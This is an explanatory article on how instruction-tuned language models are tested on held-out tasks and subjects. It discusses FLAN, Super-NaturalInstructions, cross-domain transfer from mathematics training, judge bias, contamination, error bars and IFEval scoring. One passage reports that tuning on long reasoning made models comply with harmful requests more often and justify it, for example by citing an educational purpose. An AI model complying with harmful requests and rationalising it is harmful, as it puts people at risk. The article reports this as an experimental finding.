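# Discipline-wide held-out test sets for instruction-tuned language models

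## What it means to test a tuned model on subjects it was not tuned for

Large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, go through two broad stages of training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. Developers then adapt it to follow users' requests. The basic method is instruction tuning, which trains the model further on requests paired with good responses. Users may ask the tuned model about any subject, from radiology to contract law, but the tuning data may cover only some subjects.

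A discipline-wide held-out test set measures how well a tuned model answers questions from many disciplines. A discipline is the smallest subject unit for which the test reports a score, such as radiology or logic. Related disciplines form a field, such as formal science. "Held-out" means kept out of training, but a test may hold out a handful of questions or a whole subject, and a score means something different in each case.

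### Instruction tuning

*Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple training pair. The request is "Please translate this sentence to French: 'The dog runs.'" and the response is "Le chien court." Training makes the response more probable given the request. If s is the request and t₁, t₂, … are the words or word pieces of the response, training lowers the sum of −log p(tⱼ | s, t₁, …, tⱼ₋₁) over the responses in all pairs. The words of the request serve only as context and add no terms to the sum.

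Wei and colleagues drew their pairs from 62 existing datasets, taking at most 30,000 examples from each. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) estimates the total at about a million pairs. These still leave out most of what users ask for. Developers expect the model to handle the rest partly because it learns something general from the pairs. A model trained on translation, summarising and question answering, each worded in several ways, has practised working out what a user is asking for.

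The other reason for the expectation is that the model already knows a lot before tuning starts. According to the superficial alignment hypothesis, a model learns nearly all its knowledge in pretraining, and tuning merely makes that knowledge easy to call up. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, made this measurable as the length of the shortest program that can reach a certain score when given access to the model. They tried mathematics, translation and instruction following, and for some of these tasks 151 kilobytes was enough for strong performance. Critics of the hypothesis point out that on many tasks scores keep rising through much more tuning, which would be odd if tuning only made existing knowledge easier to use. Vergara-Browne and colleagues can explain some of this, since they found that a model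 that has only been pretrained may need megabytes or gigabytes of adaptation before its score levels off, while a tuned model may need far less.

So there is good reason to expect the effects of tuning to carry over to some extent to requests outside the tuning data. Experiments are needed to measure how much carries over and how far from the tuning data it extends.

### Three things a test can hold out

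The least demanding test uses held-out questions of a kind the model was tuned on. For example, a model tuned to label film reviews as positive or negative is tested on a film review that was not in the tuning data.

A harder test gives the same model a kind of task it was never tuned on, such as deciding whether one sentence follows logically from another.

A test can also hold out a domain, meaning a subject area of any size. For example, a model tuned only on mathematics is given questions about law, perhaps in exactly the same format as the mathematics questions.

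*OPT-IML* (Iyer, Lin and colleagues, 2022) tested models on three levels of held-out data in one experiment: new examples of tasks used in tuning, new tasks from categories used in tuning, and tasks from categories left out entirely. The categories are types of task, such as question answering or sentiment analysis, so a subject like law or medicine could appear in both the tuning data and the left-out categories. Testing a model on new subjects therefore needs a separate design.

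A good score on new questions of a familiar kind is weak evidence of performance in new domains, because a model can achieve it with patterns that hold only in the domains it was tuned on. Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, tuned a small model (1.7 billion parameters) on 40,000 planning problems from ten domains, each with its own rules, such as loading a ferry or stacking blocks. The model produced valid plans for 82.9% of 1,000 new problems from those domains, but for none of 500 problems from two other domains. Performance also dropped sharply when the researchers replaced meaningful names with arbitrary symbols without changing the logic of the problems, which suggests that the model had relied on the wording. The zero is an extreme case, since it comes from one small model with very narrow tuning.

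Larger comparisons find a milder version of the same pattern with a different tuning method, reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and training rewards the good ones. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 models tuned this way with the versions they started from. Accuracy rose by 2.87 points on tests from the domains used in tuning and fell by 3.19 points on tests from other domains. The kind of reasoning mattered, as gains carried over between mathematics and programming but not from either of them to law, finance or medicine. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) reports that tuning on mathematics improved results on unseen mathematics tests, both easy and hard, but barely changed results on programming or on SuperGPQA, a set of exam questions from 285 graduate subjects. The larger models got worse at logic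 puzzles.

All of these studies hold domains out of the tuning data only, and pretraining has usually covered those domains already. A model tuned only on mathematics has still been pretrained on court judgments and legal textbooks. That coverage may determine which domains benefit from tuning on others. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) reports such gains in mathematics, programming and science, but little gain in logic puzzles and work with tables, which are rarer in pretraining text.

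It is hard to find truly unfamiliar material for a model trained on much of the web. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) used a toy model trained from scratch on simple machine-written stories, then showed it stories with spelling mistakes, which its training text should not have contained. Nobody has that control with full-sized models, so "held out" normally refers to the tuning data. A test on a held-out domain measures whether tuning on other subjects left the model able to use what it saw about that domain in pretraining.

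### Ways of scoring an answer

For some tasks, a program can check the answer. Belcamino and colleagues used a plan validator that checks whether each action is permissible at that point in the plan and whether the last one reaches the goal. It gives no partial credit, and any valid plan passes, even if it differs from the one in the dataset. These checks require few resources and are repeatable, but they suit few subjects outside mathematics and programming.

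Multiple-choice answers can be scored the same way in every subject, by comparing the letter the model chose with the letter in the key. Guessing among four options gets a quarter of the questions right on average, so a score of 30% is barely better than chance. The format also doesn't test much of what tuning is meant to improve. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) observed in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* that tests with short fixed answers hardly distinguished tuned chat models from the untuned models they were built from, although users strongly preferred the tuned ones.

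For essays, explanations and advice, test builders often use a model judge, a language model that grades the answers of other models or picks the better of two. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4, then the strongest judge available, agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. They also found systematic leanings:

- **Towards the first answer shown.** Given two very similar answers in both orders, GPT-4 returned the same verdict in only 65% of cases. In 30% it favoured whichever answer came first. An early Claude model was consistent in 24%.
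- **Towards long answers.** The researchers padded 23 answers with a reworded copy of a list already in them. Two of the three judges rated the padded version higher in 91% of cases, GPT-4 in 9%.

The usual remedy for a judge's bias towards the first answer is to ask it twice, swapping the order of the answers, and record a win only if both verdicts agree.

Newer judges do better, but estimates of how much better conflict. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, audited 21 judges. The share of wins going to the first position differed from one half by 0.002 to 0.192, depending on the judge, and the correlation between extra length and winning was below 0.011 for all of them. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested five judges and found almost no position bias, but three clearly favoured longer answers, one slightly favoured shorter ones, and one was neutral.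 Two of the three that favoured longer answers, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, had shown practically no such preference in Norman and colleagues' audit.

The difference probably comes from the answers each study used. Soumik paired each answer with an inflated version of itself, so an unbiased judge should have called a tie, whereas Norman and colleagues used ordinary answers that differed in quality as well as length. A judge's measured bias depends on the set-up, so a figure from one test may not carry over to another. The largest effect Soumik measured was a preference for answers formatted with headings and bullet points over plain prose with the same content.

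Judges are also weaker in subjects where answers are either right or wrong. In 20 trials with mathematics questions, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer 14 times without a reference solution and 3 times with one. A judge may also give higher scores to a familiar style when the training data came from its own model family.

### Contamination

Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close variants of them, in a model's training data. It can happen without any intent to cheat. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists the common routes, including web pages that discuss the questions and tuning datasets that contain similar ones. Developers filter their data, but mostly by matching strings of text, which misses paraphrases.

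In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched part of the published training data of the model Olmo 3. For every question in MBPP, a test of short programming tasks, they found at least one equivalent in different words. The best standard filter they tried removed 6.5% of the equivalents they found for another programming test and well under 1% of those for MBPP.

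Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, measured how much a model's score rises when its training data includes the test answers. Singh wrote new multiple-choice tasks whose answers nobody could work out from the questions, then trained one copy of a model on the answers to half the tasks and a second copy on the answers to the other half. Comparing the copies on the same tasks, Singh found that exposure to the answers added between 3.2 and 10.7 points, and most of the gain remained after rewording. The training repeated each fact many times, so the figures show that the effect is real but can't be used to correct published scores.

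Contamination can also raise scores on questions that never leaked. Spiesberger and colleagues tuned Olmo 3 on one half of MuSR, a set of reasoning problems, and accuracy on the other half rose from 66% to 87%. The score on a related test did not change, but the model was near guessing level on it from the start, so that result is weak evidence either way. In the same study, tuning on reworded MBPP tasks raised the score on a second programming test from 55% to 67%, so this kind of tuning sometimes teaches skills that carry over to other tests. The MuSR result is still a warning about tests that hold out only single questions, because accuracy rose on the unseen half even though none of its questions had leaked.

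### Averages and chance error

Broad test sets often publish a per-domain breakdown, a table with a separate score for each domain. Most readers look at the overall score, which can be either a question-weighted average, where domains with more questions count for more, or a domain-weighted average, where every domain counts equally. Hu and colleagues pool their tests using a question-weighted average.

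The choice can reverse a ranking. Take an invented test with 900 physics questions and 100 law questions:

| | Physics (900) | Law (100) | Question-weighted | Domain-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 40% | 76% | 60% |
| Model B | 70% | 80% | 71% | 75% |

Model A answers 760 of the 1,000 questions correctly and Model B answers 710, so A leads by five points. Averaging the two domain scores instead puts B ahead by fifteen. The question-weighted figure is the chance that a model correctly answers a question picked at random from this test, so it depends on how many questions the builders collected in each subject. The domain-weighted figure is usually the better guide to breadth, but it weights small and large domains equally, and scores in small domains are less certain.

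The standard error puts a number on that uncertainty. It is the typical size of the chance error in a score that comes from having asked only a limited number of questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger pool of questions that the builders could have asked. If the model gets a share p of n questions right, and each question counts as right or wrong, the standard error is

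√(p(1 − p)/n).

A model that scores 70% on 50 questions has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3/50) = 0.065, or 6.5 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 57% to 83%. With 500 questions, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3/500) = 0.020, or 2 points, and the interval runs from 66% to 74%. Ten times as many questions cut the standard error by a factor of about three, because it shrinks with the square root of the number of questions.

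For Model B in the table, the standard error is 1.5 points in physics and 4 points in law. It is 1.4 points for the question-weighted average and 2.1 points for the domain-weighted average, where nearly all of the error comes from the 100 law questions.

The formula can fail at the small test sizes common in single disciplines. If a model answers 50 out of 50 questions correctly, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which cannot be right. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends against such error bars for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. When several questions share a passage, a model that misreads it may miss them all, and on one reading test Miller found that the true standard error was three times the simple one. When results are split into a hundred disciplines, a few scores will also stand out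 by luck alone.

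## Holding out whole kinds of task: FLAN, Super-NaturalInstructions and later training experiments

Researchers who tune a model themselves know what the tuning data contains, so they can leave something out, test the model on it, and compare the result with the same model's result before tuning. The first large experiments of this kind left out types of language task, and more recent ones left out whole subjects.

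### FLAN: removing a cluster before testing it

In 2021 Wei and colleagues tuned a Google model with 137 billion parameters to produce FLAN. They sorted their 62 datasets into twelve clusters by type of task, such as translation, sentiment analysis (labelling a text as positive or negative) and natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another). For each cluster they tested, they tuned a separate copy of the model on data that excluded that cluster.

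This rule is stricter than leaving out a single dataset. Several datasets test natural language inference, so a model tuned on one of them has already been trained on the task in the others. Wei and colleagues also removed closely related clusters. When they tested inference, they left out the paraphrase cluster, because judging whether two sentences mean the same thing is much like judging whether one follows from the other. They acknowledged that the boundaries between clusters are partly subjective.

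Tuning improved scores on most of the held-out datasets, but it helped less when the task was to finish a sentence. On seven such tests of commonsense reasoning and coreference (working out what a pronoun refers to), FLAN beat the untuned model on only three. Pretraining already teaches a model to continue text, so an instruction adds little on these tasks.

Wei and colleagues then asked whether tuning on more kinds of task improves results on new kinds. They held out three clusters at once: inference, commonsense reasoning and closed-book question answering, where the model answers factual questions without a source text. They also excluded two similar clusters, leaving seven for tuning. They tuned one model on the largest cluster, another on the two largest, and so on up to all seven.

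The average score on the three held-out clusters rose as Wei and colleagues added training clusters, and it was still rising when they added the seventh. Sentiment analysis added almost nothing. The experiment doesn't show which clusters were most useful, because they were added in a fixed order, and sentiment analysis might have helped more if it had come first. Each new cluster also brought more datasets, so the gain could come from the number of datasets as well as the number of task types.

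Wei and colleagues also tuned the model on the same inputs and outputs without the instructions, and scores on held-out clusters were much lower. They then repeated the instruction tuning on smaller models. Instruction tuning improved results on held-out tasks for models with 68 and 137 billion parameters but worsened them for models with 8 billion or fewer. They suggested that learning about 40 tasks may use up a small model's whole capacity.

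### Super-NaturalInstructions: 119 unseen English tasks

A year later, *Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) applied the idea to 1,616 tasks of 76 types in 55 languages. About 88 contributors, including students on a university course, took tasks from existing datasets and from intermediate steps of crowdsourcing projects, or invented simple ones such as finding the longest palindrome in a string. Each task has a definition, averaging 57 words, and usually examples of right and wrong answers.

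The researchers chose twelve task categories by hand for testing, aiming for a mix of short and long texts and of labelling and writing. These categories contain 154 tasks, 119 of them in English, and the test uses at most 100 questions from each task. The researchers then removed every training task that shared a source dataset with a test task, because the model might otherwise have been trained on the same texts with different questions. This left 757 training tasks for the English test.

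The team made Tk-Instruct by tuning the 11-billion-parameter version of Google's T5 model. At test time the prompt contains the task's definition and two solved examples, so "unseen" means only that the tuning data contained nothing from the task. A version with 3 billion parameters scored 54.3 with the examples and 45.0 when the researchers trained and tested it on definitions alone.

The scores are on a scale called ROUGE-L, which measures how far the wording of an answer overlaps with a reference answer. Let L be the length of the longest series of words that occurs in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. Divide L by the number of words in the answer to get P, and by the number of words in the reference to get R. The score is

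2PR/(P + R),

usually multiplied by 100. Suppose the reference is "The patient should take the drug" and the model answers "The patient should not take the drug". All six reference words occur in order in the seven-word answer, so P = 6/7, R = 1 and the score is 92, although the answer is the opposite of the correct one.

Untuned T5 scored 30.2, hardly more than the 28.5 a program gets by copying the answer from one of the solved examples. Tuning on other tasks raised T5 to 62.0. To estimate how high the score could go, Wang and colleagues also tuned T5 on up to 1,000 examples from each of the test tasks, which gave 74.3. Tuning on unrelated types of task produced about 72% of the gain from tuning on the test tasks directly.

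In every test category, Tk-Instruct also outscored all the other models without such direct training but remained clearly behind the directly trained T5. The scores are less meaningful for question rewriting and grammar correction, where a model can score well by copying the input unchanged because most of the words are already right.

Human judges supported the overall result. Crowdworkers rated Tk-Instruct's answer at least as good as the reference in 77% of cases, and human ratings correlated with ROUGE-L scores at 0.998 across the systems tested. That correlation is between overall scores, so ROUGE-L could still be inaccurate in a single category.

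### More tasks or more examples of each

Super-NaturalInstructions has enough tasks to test the effects of the number of tasks and the number of examples separately, whereas both numbers grew together in FLAN's experiment. Wang and colleagues found that each doubling of the number of training tasks, up to the full 757, raised scores by roughly the same number of points. When they varied the number of examples per task, scores stopped improving at about 64.

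Using a larger model and tuning on more tasks could partly substitute for each other. The "large" version of T5 scored 48.0 after tuning on all 757 tasks, while the bigger 3-billion-parameter version scored 48.4 after tuning on 128. These results also suggest that FLAN's finding about small models was specific to its set-up, since T5 gained a lot from tuning at sizes well below 8 billion parameters.

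Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024), in *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks*, tested the effect of instruction variety using artificial tasks they could control completely. Each instruction gives a rule for replacing one string of letters with another, and the model must apply it to a longer string. They trained small models from scratch on a million examples each time, changing only the number of rules the examples covered. Models trained on fewer than 300 rules never learned to apply new ones, even with thousands of examples per rule, while those trained on 1,000 or more always did. The change came abruptly at around 400 rules.

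The models failed on less restricted rules when all the training rules had one restricted form, such as replacing only strings of repeated letters. Training on a mix of three restricted forms fixed this. A pretrained model, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, also did better with more varied instructions on a harder version of the task. The threshold of 400 is specific to this toy problem, but the experiment supports the finding from real tasks that, beyond a modest number of examples, adding a new task helps more than adding examples of an old one.

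### Types of task are not subjects

These held-out task types, like OPT-IML's categories, can share subjects with the tuning data. Wang and colleagues labeled their tasks with 33 domains, including politics and medicine, but did not use those labels to split training from test.

The tasks also came from research on language processing, which produces datasets for labelling, extracting and rewriting text and for answering short questions. Wang and colleagues noted that their collection leans towards short answers and English. Very little of the collection resembles checking an engineering load calculation or drafting a contract, so a perfect score on all 119 tasks would leave most fields of work untested.

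### Training on mathematics, testing elsewhere

More recent experiments hold out whole subjects. They usually train on mathematics because a program can check the answers. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tuned copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, Alibaba's pretrained model with 14 billion parameters, on about 47,000 mathematics problems in two ways. In supervised tuning, the model learned to reproduce a larger model's worked solutions that had correct final answers. In reinforcement learning, the reward depended only on the final answer.

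They tested the models on four mathematics tests, four tests of other reasoning (science, programming, planning and medical exam questions) and four tests that need little reasoning. The table gives the average accuracy in each group:

| | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Little reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 27.7% | 30.2% | 45.7% |
| Supervised tuning | 49.8% | 45.3% | 21.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.8% | 51.0% | 53.2% |

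The paper prints 60.0% for reinforcement learning on other reasoning, but the four scores behind it average 51.0%.

Both methods nearly doubled accuracy in mathematics. Outside mathematics, supervised tuning seems to have improved performance on reasoning tasks but seriously harmed it on other tasks, while reinforcement learning improved performance on both. Huan and colleagues found a similar pattern in more than 20 released models.

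The averages combine very different results, though. On the planning test, accuracy rose from 10.7% to 68.6% with supervised tuning and to 65.4% with reinforcement learning. The questions are yes-or-no or multiple-choice, so 10.7% is far below what guessing would score, and much of the rise probably came from giving answers in a form the scoring program could read. Supervised tuning raised the average on the other reasoning tests by only about 1 point, and reinforcement learning raised it by about 10. On the medical exam questions, accuracy started at 37.6%, fell to 34.8% with supervised tuning and rose to 40.2% with reinforcement learning.

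The same caution applies to the losses. After supervised tuning, accuracy on a test of spotting invented facts fell from 35.7% to 2.3%. A model that had lost the ability and was guessing would still get about half of yes-or-no questions right. Huan and colleagues found that supervised tuning had made words like "wait" and "alternatively" more likely, even in a resignation email. The model may therefore have written long deliberations where the test expected a short answer.

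They also measured how far tuning had moved the model's word probabilities, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. On IFEval, a test of simple checkable instructions, the divergence was 0.019 after reinforcement learning and 0.283 after supervised tuning on solutions without long reasoning. This may explain the smaller losses, since a model that changes less has less opportunity to get worse. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) likewise reports that, among models trained only on mathematics, reinforcement learning did less damage to skills that don't involve reasoning, but its gains outside mathematics were limited.

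### Longer and better supervised tuning

Later work found better results for supervised tuning. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) tuned the same Qwen model on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long worked solutions. After one pass through the data, they found a large gain in mathematics and small gains or losses elsewhere, as Huan and colleagues had. They then continued for eight passes. On several tests outside mathematics, scores first dipped, then recovered and finally rose above those of the untuned model. Stopping during the dip would therefore make it seem that supervised tuning does not carry over.

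The content of the solutions mattered as much as the length of training. Ren and colleagues compared four tuning sets of the same size. The scores below cover mathematics (MATH500), programming (LiveCodeBench), graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) and IFEval:

| Tuning data | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA Diamond | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8% | 37.5% | 44.1% | 64.2% |
| Mathematics, with long reasoning | 95.1% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 68.9% |
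| Mathematics, final solutions only | 82.4% | 40.3% | 48.3% | 71.7% |
| Mathematics, human solutions of uneven quality | 74.8% | 20.4% | 38.4% | 52.8% |
| A number game, with long reasoning | 91.5% | 43.8% | 53.0% | 61.3% |

In the number game, the model combines given numbers to reach a target. The game teaches almost no mathematics and no science, yet tuning on it raised the science score by 9 points. Ren and colleagues attribute this gain to habits in the worked solutions, such as checking a result and going back after a dead end. The poor human solutions lowered all four scores, including mathematics. The same mathematics problems can therefore raise or lower programming performance, depending on who wrote the solutions and how.

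The benefits also depended on the model. With the same data, a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters gained little or got worse on every test. After tuning on long reasoning, all three models that the researchers checked for safety also complied with harmful requests more often. The 14-billion-parameter model justified complying, for example by citing an educational purpose, in 67% of its responses to such requests, compared with 6% before tuning.

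Ren and colleagues also ran reinforcement learning on the same model and problems with the same number of updates. Supervised tuning did better on all five reasoning tests, with mixed results on the others. They did not match total compute and do not claim that supervised tuning is better in general. Their result does rule out the simple reading of the earlier experiment, that only reinforcement learning carries over to new subjects.

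Scores from the two studies are not directly comparable. Both teams began with Qwen3-14B-Base, but before any tuning Huan and colleagues measured 60.4% on MATH500, while Ren and colleagues measured 77.8%. Differences in prompts, length limits and answer checking can shift a score by as much as tuning does, so only the change within one study is informative.

### Training on other subjects

Mathematics may be unusual as a training subject, and several teams have trained models on one domain after another to find out. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* reports training Qwen2.5 models of 7 and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 problems from each of six domains. The domains were mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles, tables and "simulation", which means predicting a program's output without running it.

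The researchers also found that training on other domains improved results on easy mathematics and programming tests much more than on competition problems in the same domains. Training the 7-billion-parameter model on only the harder mathematics problems, rather than the full range, raised its accuracy on a mathematics competition from 15.8% to 21.7% but lowered it on HumanEval, an easy programming test, from 82.3% to 73.1%.

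Training on a mixture of all six domains worked about as well in each domain as training on that domain alone, and sometimes better. The mixture contained 18,000 problems, with as many from each domain as the single-domain runs used, so the result mainly shows that the domains did not interfere with each other. The design slightly favours carry-over because the researchers saved several versions of each model during training and kept the one with the best average on all the tests, including those from held-out domains.

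Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferability for General Reasoning*, used the same six domains with smaller models and 1,000 problems per domain. Training on tables raised accuracy on simulation by 14.6 points, while training on mathematics, which was among the domains that helped the others least, raised it by 5.0. In the earlier runs, with larger models, simulation had gained little from any other domain, so how much a domain gains from training on others seems to depend on the model as well as the domain.

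Yang and colleagues give a simple account of why training on one domain can help or harm another. Training moves the model's parameters θ a small step against the gradient g₁, the direction in which the error on domain 1 rises fastest. If the step has size η, the error on domain 2 becomes approximately

E₂(θ − ηg₁) ≈ E₂(θ) − η g₁·g₂,

where g₂ is the gradient for domain 2. When the two gradients point in similar directions, the product g₁·g₂ is positive and the error on domain 2 falls as well. When they point in opposing directions, it rises. The researchers estimated these similarities during training and chose more problems from domains whose gradients agreed with the rest. This improved the average score by up to 2.8 points over a method that considered only how quickly the model was learning each domain.

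Results for law, finance and medicine are weaker. Besides comparing released models, Hu and colleagues trained three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, each on 40,000 problems from one domain: mathematics, programming or knowledge-based questions. None of the three improved significantly on the other two domains combined. The copy trained on mathematics gained 3.1 points on mathematics and lost 1.8 elsewhere. The copy trained on knowledge-based questions improved in mathematics but got worse on knowledge tests, which covered medicine, law, finance and fact-checking. Hu and colleagues take this as a sign that such subjects share few patterns of reasoning. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model given the same mathematics training gained 6.5 points on mathematics and a small but significant 1.4 elsewhere.

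Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, report far larger gains. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on sets of 5,000 prompts, varying both the prompts and the source of the reward. A program checked the answers to mathematics problems, and a reward model trained on human preferences scored whole responses to open-ended chat requests. They also tried supervised tuning on 5,000 mathematics solutions. AlpacaEval, in the last column, measures how often a model judge prefers the trained model's answers to those of a reference model, corrected for length.

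| Training | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA Diamond | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 58.5% | 43.4% | 4.3% |
| Mathematics, supervised | 65.8% | 62.2% | 10.1% | 5.2% |
| Mathematics, reinforcement learning | 79.8% | 82.9% | 43.4% | 29.9% |
| Chat, reinforcement learning | 79.2% | 82.3% | 49.0% | 61.2% |

Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised the programming score by 24 points, and training on chat raised the mathematics score as much as training on mathematics did. The science scores are less clear. GPQA Diamond has 198 four-option questions, so each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points, and the chat model's 5.6-point lead could be chance. The score of 10.1% after supervised tuning is well below the 25% expected from guessing, which again suggests unusable answers. This low score also fits the dip that Ren and colleagues found, since the model was small and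 the training short.

The models' starting points probably explain much of the difference between these gains and the losses that Hu and colleagues measured. Qwen3-4B-Base was fresh from pretraining, and almost any tuning that rewards complete, correct answers can teach such a model to use what it learned in pretraining. The 1.5-billion-parameter model had already learned to write out long solutions. Consistent with this, Yin and colleagues found that 1,000 prompts were enough to produce most of the gain in mathematics and programming. The gain came from more than better formatting, since the share of MATH500 answers with faulty reasoning fell from 26.6% to about 20%. An experiment that starts from a model fresh from pretraining therefore measures both learning to answer at all and learning something that carries over from the training subject.

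Researchers have begun to apply the design to agents, models that act step by step in a computer environment. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) reports that cutting the training domains from eight to four did not significantly reduce performance, even in the domains left out. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) reports large losses. An agent's success rate in a simulated online shop fell by 56.4% after reinforcement learning on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. The results may differ because terminal tasks all involve typing commands, whereas a puzzle and a shop have little in common.

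The shopping result also shows that researchers need to state which stages of training left out a domain. The reinforcement learning left out the shop in both cases, but the success rate fell by only 11.2% when the earlier supervised tuning had included it.

### Why a claim of generalisation needs known training data

Suppose a company releases a model that scores 80% in pharmacology. The company may have tuned it on thousands of pharmacology questions or on none, and nobody outside the company can tell which. The model had to generalise beyond its tuning data only if the company used none.

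Wang and colleagues had this problem when they compared Tk-Instruct with InstructGPT, an OpenAI model about 16 times its size. Tk-Instruct scored higher, 62.0 to 52.1, but OpenAI had not released InstructGPT's tuning data, so Wang and colleagues could not tell whether it had already been trained on some of the test tasks. Even published data may not be enough. Hu and colleagues selected released models whose training data was public, but many had been trained on several domains at once and with different methods, so they then trained three models of their own.

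A controlled experiment gives the same questions to two copies of one model that differ only in their tuning. Both copies were pretrained on the same text, including any pharmacology it contained. If the copy tuned on mathematics does better in pharmacology by more than chance error, the mathematics tuning caused the improvement. The experiment can also show that tuning made the model worse, which readers can't tell from a released model's score unless its developer publishes the version from before tuning.

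The design explains only how much training changed a score. In the medical exam result above, mathematics training accounts for the 2.6 points that reinforcement learning added, but the model already scored 37.6 points before that. The tuning data also needs checking for reworded test questions, because a set of mathematics problems can include physics or finance questions.

Holding out one domain at a time takes a separate training run for each, as it did for FLAN's clusters, which limits how many subjects the design can cover. So far the experiments have used a handful of broad domains and mostly models with 32 billion parameters or fewer. A test set with 126 disciplines would need 126 runs. Researchers therefore mostly give such sets to finished models, whose tuning data only the developer knows. GLAN, whose developers generated their own tuning data, is a partial exception. For the other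 models, a score in a discipline measures how well the model answers questions there but does not show whether it had to generalise to do so.

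## IFEval, and what happened when its constraints were changed

Developers often publish a new model's score on IFEval, which tests whether the model's answers to requests also follow constraints on their form, such as "use at least 400 words" or "do not use any commas". IFEval has only 25 types of constraint, and a developer can train a model on all of them using new prompts. A high score might therefore reflect practice on those types rather than a general ability to follow constraints. To find out, researchers built IFBench, a second test with the same format but different constraints.

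### How IFEval works

Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, wanted a test that needed neither human graders, who are slow and expensive, nor a model judge, which may be wrong. They left out requests like "write with a funny tone" and kept to constraints that a short program can check. The 25 types fall into nine groups:

| Group | Types | Example |
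|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 4 | Use a given word N times |
| Language | 1 | Answer only in a given language |
| Length | 4 | Use at least, around or at most N words |
| Detectable content | 2 | Add a postscript |
| Detectable format | 6 | Use exactly N bullet points |
| Combination | 2 | Give two different responses |
| Case | 3 | Use no capital letters |
| Start and end | 2 | Finish with an exact phrase |
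| Punctuation | 1 | Use no commas |

Many constraint types have a slot for a number or a word, so "at least 400 words" and "at most 150 words" are the same type with different values.

Zhou and colleagues wrote the 541 prompts in four steps. They first added one to three randomly chosen constraints to each of a set of simple requests, such as "write an essay". Random choice can produce contradictions, such as five paragraphs in under 20 words, so they next used a language model to find illogical prompts and removed them. They then had a model reword the rest, because a model tested on a single phrasing might have learned only that phrasing. Finally, they checked and edited every prompt by hand.

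Inspect Evals' *IFEval*, a version of the test from the UK AI Security Institute, shows one of these prompts. The model must summarize the Wikipedia page on Raymond III, Count of Tripoli, in at least 300 words, use no commas and highlight at least three section titles. The program looks for commas and counts the words and the passages between asterisks, which mark highlighting.

Suppose a model begins with the line "Sure, here is the summary:" and continues with 298 words that contain three highlighted titles and no commas. The opening line brings the total to 303 words, so the response passes the length check. It also passes the highlighting check, but the comma after "Sure" makes it fail the comma check. Under strict scoring, the response fails the prompt even though it meets two of the three constraints.

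Loose scoring allows for this kind of slip. The program tries every combination of removing the asterisks, the first line and the last line, which gives eight versions of the response, including the original. A constraint counts as followed if any version passes. In the example, removing the first line gets rid of the comma but leaves only 298 words, which is too few. The response still passes all three checks, even though no single version does, because different versions can pass different checks. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that loose scoring accepts some responses it shouldn't, and they use it only alongside strict scoring.

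Strict and loose scoring each give the percentage of prompts and the percentage of individual constraints that a model followed, for a total of four scores. GPT-4 followed every constraint in 76.9% of prompts under strict scoring, and it followed 85.4% of individual constraints under loose scoring. Inspect Evals averages the four scores, which would give GPT-4 81.3%. Published IFEval scores are therefore comparable only if they were calculated the same way.

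When a model fails an IFEval prompt, it usually breaks only one constraint. *On the Information Loss of Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) reports that a tuned Qwen model with 7 billion parameters followed 647 of the test's 834 constraints and passed 380 of its 541 prompts. The 187 broken constraints fall in the other 161 prompts, so at least 135 of those prompts failed on a single constraint.

### What the checks can and cannot measure

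IFEval's main advantage is that its checks are inexpensive, repeatable, and independent of anyone's opinion. Scores from a model judge are less stable. Zhou and Shbita (2026) of IBM Research found in *Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models* that scores on ComplexBench, a test graded partly by a model, varied by up to 2% when the same judge graded the same responses again. IFEval's 541 prompts are enough for a fairly precise overall score (GPT-4's 76.9% has a standard error of 1.8 points), although GLAN's developers complained about the test's size.

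IFEval also seems to measure something that knowledge tests don't. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data* (2026) reports that tuning on a selected part of a dataset improved results on tests of knowledge and answer quality, but that the model tuned on the full dataset did best on IFEval in all four settings.

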